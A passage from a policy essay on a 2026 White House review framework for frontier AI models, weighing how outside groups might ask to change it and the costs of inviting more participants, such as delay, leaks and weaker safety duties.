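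Another option is to leave much of the checking to private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing organisations to certify developers who choose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models. Competition could give small companies a cheaper option, but it could also reward the most lenient certifier. The proposal includes safeguards against this.

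### How three outsiders might rewrite one rule

According to Axios, the White House framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The requests below are inferences from positions that organisations published in 2024 and 2025, before the framework existed. None of these organisations is known to have made these requests.

| Who is asking | Published position | Change they might request |
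|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developer | Meta wants federal agencies to use open models; Cloudflare wants open models to move freely between countries | Make the exemption permanent, and bar agencies from favouring reviewed models when they buy |
| Company with a closed biological model | Johnson & Johnson wants voluntary standards; protein designers want officials to consult scientists before imposing safeguards | List the abilities that count as national security risks, and confirm in writing whether a model is covered |
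| Public interest group | The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants public comment before agencies buy AI; the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wants enforceable bias audits | Publish the rule for comment, and add discrimination and other harms to people's rights |

The open-weight developer would mostly want to keep what it has. It would have good reason to worry, because officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). It might also ask for the right to volunteer a model for review, since Nolan found that smaller labs fear closed models will gain an advantage as "government-approved".

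At least one American start-up that develops open-weight models, Reflection AI, attended an early briefing on the planned order with OpenAI and Anthropic on May 19, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). It is unclear whether Reflection AI asked for the exemption.

If officials extended the rule to open models, they would have to rewrite some of its duties. Ball points out that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power, so the developer can't guarantee they will stay in place. A duty to test the model before release would still make sense.

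The vague words matter more to the biological company than the exemption does, because they leave it unsure whether a leading protein model is covered. A compute threshold would be clearer, but protein designers have told the government that they distrust that measure. Ball adds that fixed thresholds gradually come to cover smaller firms, and that a relative term like "state of the art" avoids this problem if officials define it properly.

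The public interest group would ask for different things from the other two. If the reviews also covered discrimination, they would include far more models, since a small hiring tool can discriminate as badly as a large chatbot. Some groups might also want the reviews to be compulsory. The EFF might ask only for publication and public comment, because its published concerns are mainly about what the government buys and uses.

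Officials could not grant every request, because some would narrow the rule and others would broaden it. But published definitions would help all three outsiders, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which also have to guess what "state of the art" means. Officials could have learned this from any one of the three outsiders.

### The case against inviting more people

Wei and colleagues recommend wider participation but concede that it can slow policy down and that AI moves fast. The June order gave agencies 60 days to build the framework, while the European Union spent ten months on its code of practice. A lab could release several models in that time, each without a review. Delay also benefits companies that would prefer no rule. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries held off regulation by calling for more evidence, and a company could use repeated consultations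 in the same way.

A longer guest list makes leaks more likely. If each person at a briefing has a 2% chance of passing on what they hear, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% with 20 people and 87% with 100. The added risk matters mainly for the details of the cyber test, because reporters had the framework's main points within hours of the August briefing.

More participants could also weaken safety duties. Each company can object to a requirement it finds difficult, and officials who want agreement may remove these requirements one by one. Some removals will be justified, as some were with California's SB 1047. But officials hear most clearly from the companies that would have to pay for a test, while the people it might protect don't know that it could protect them. In the Action Plan comments, start-up investors opposed regulation more strongly than several of the largest companies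 did, so a meeting with more start-ups might well produce a weaker rule than a meeting with frontier labs alone.

In the 2006 study, agencies moved further towards business when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. AI policy may not follow the same pattern, but it would be unwise to assume that adding companies dilutes the industry's influence. If officials had invited ten start-ups to join the six companies that reporters named at the August briefing, the discussion would have covered more business models but still had no university, union or consumer group to object when all sixteen companies agreed.
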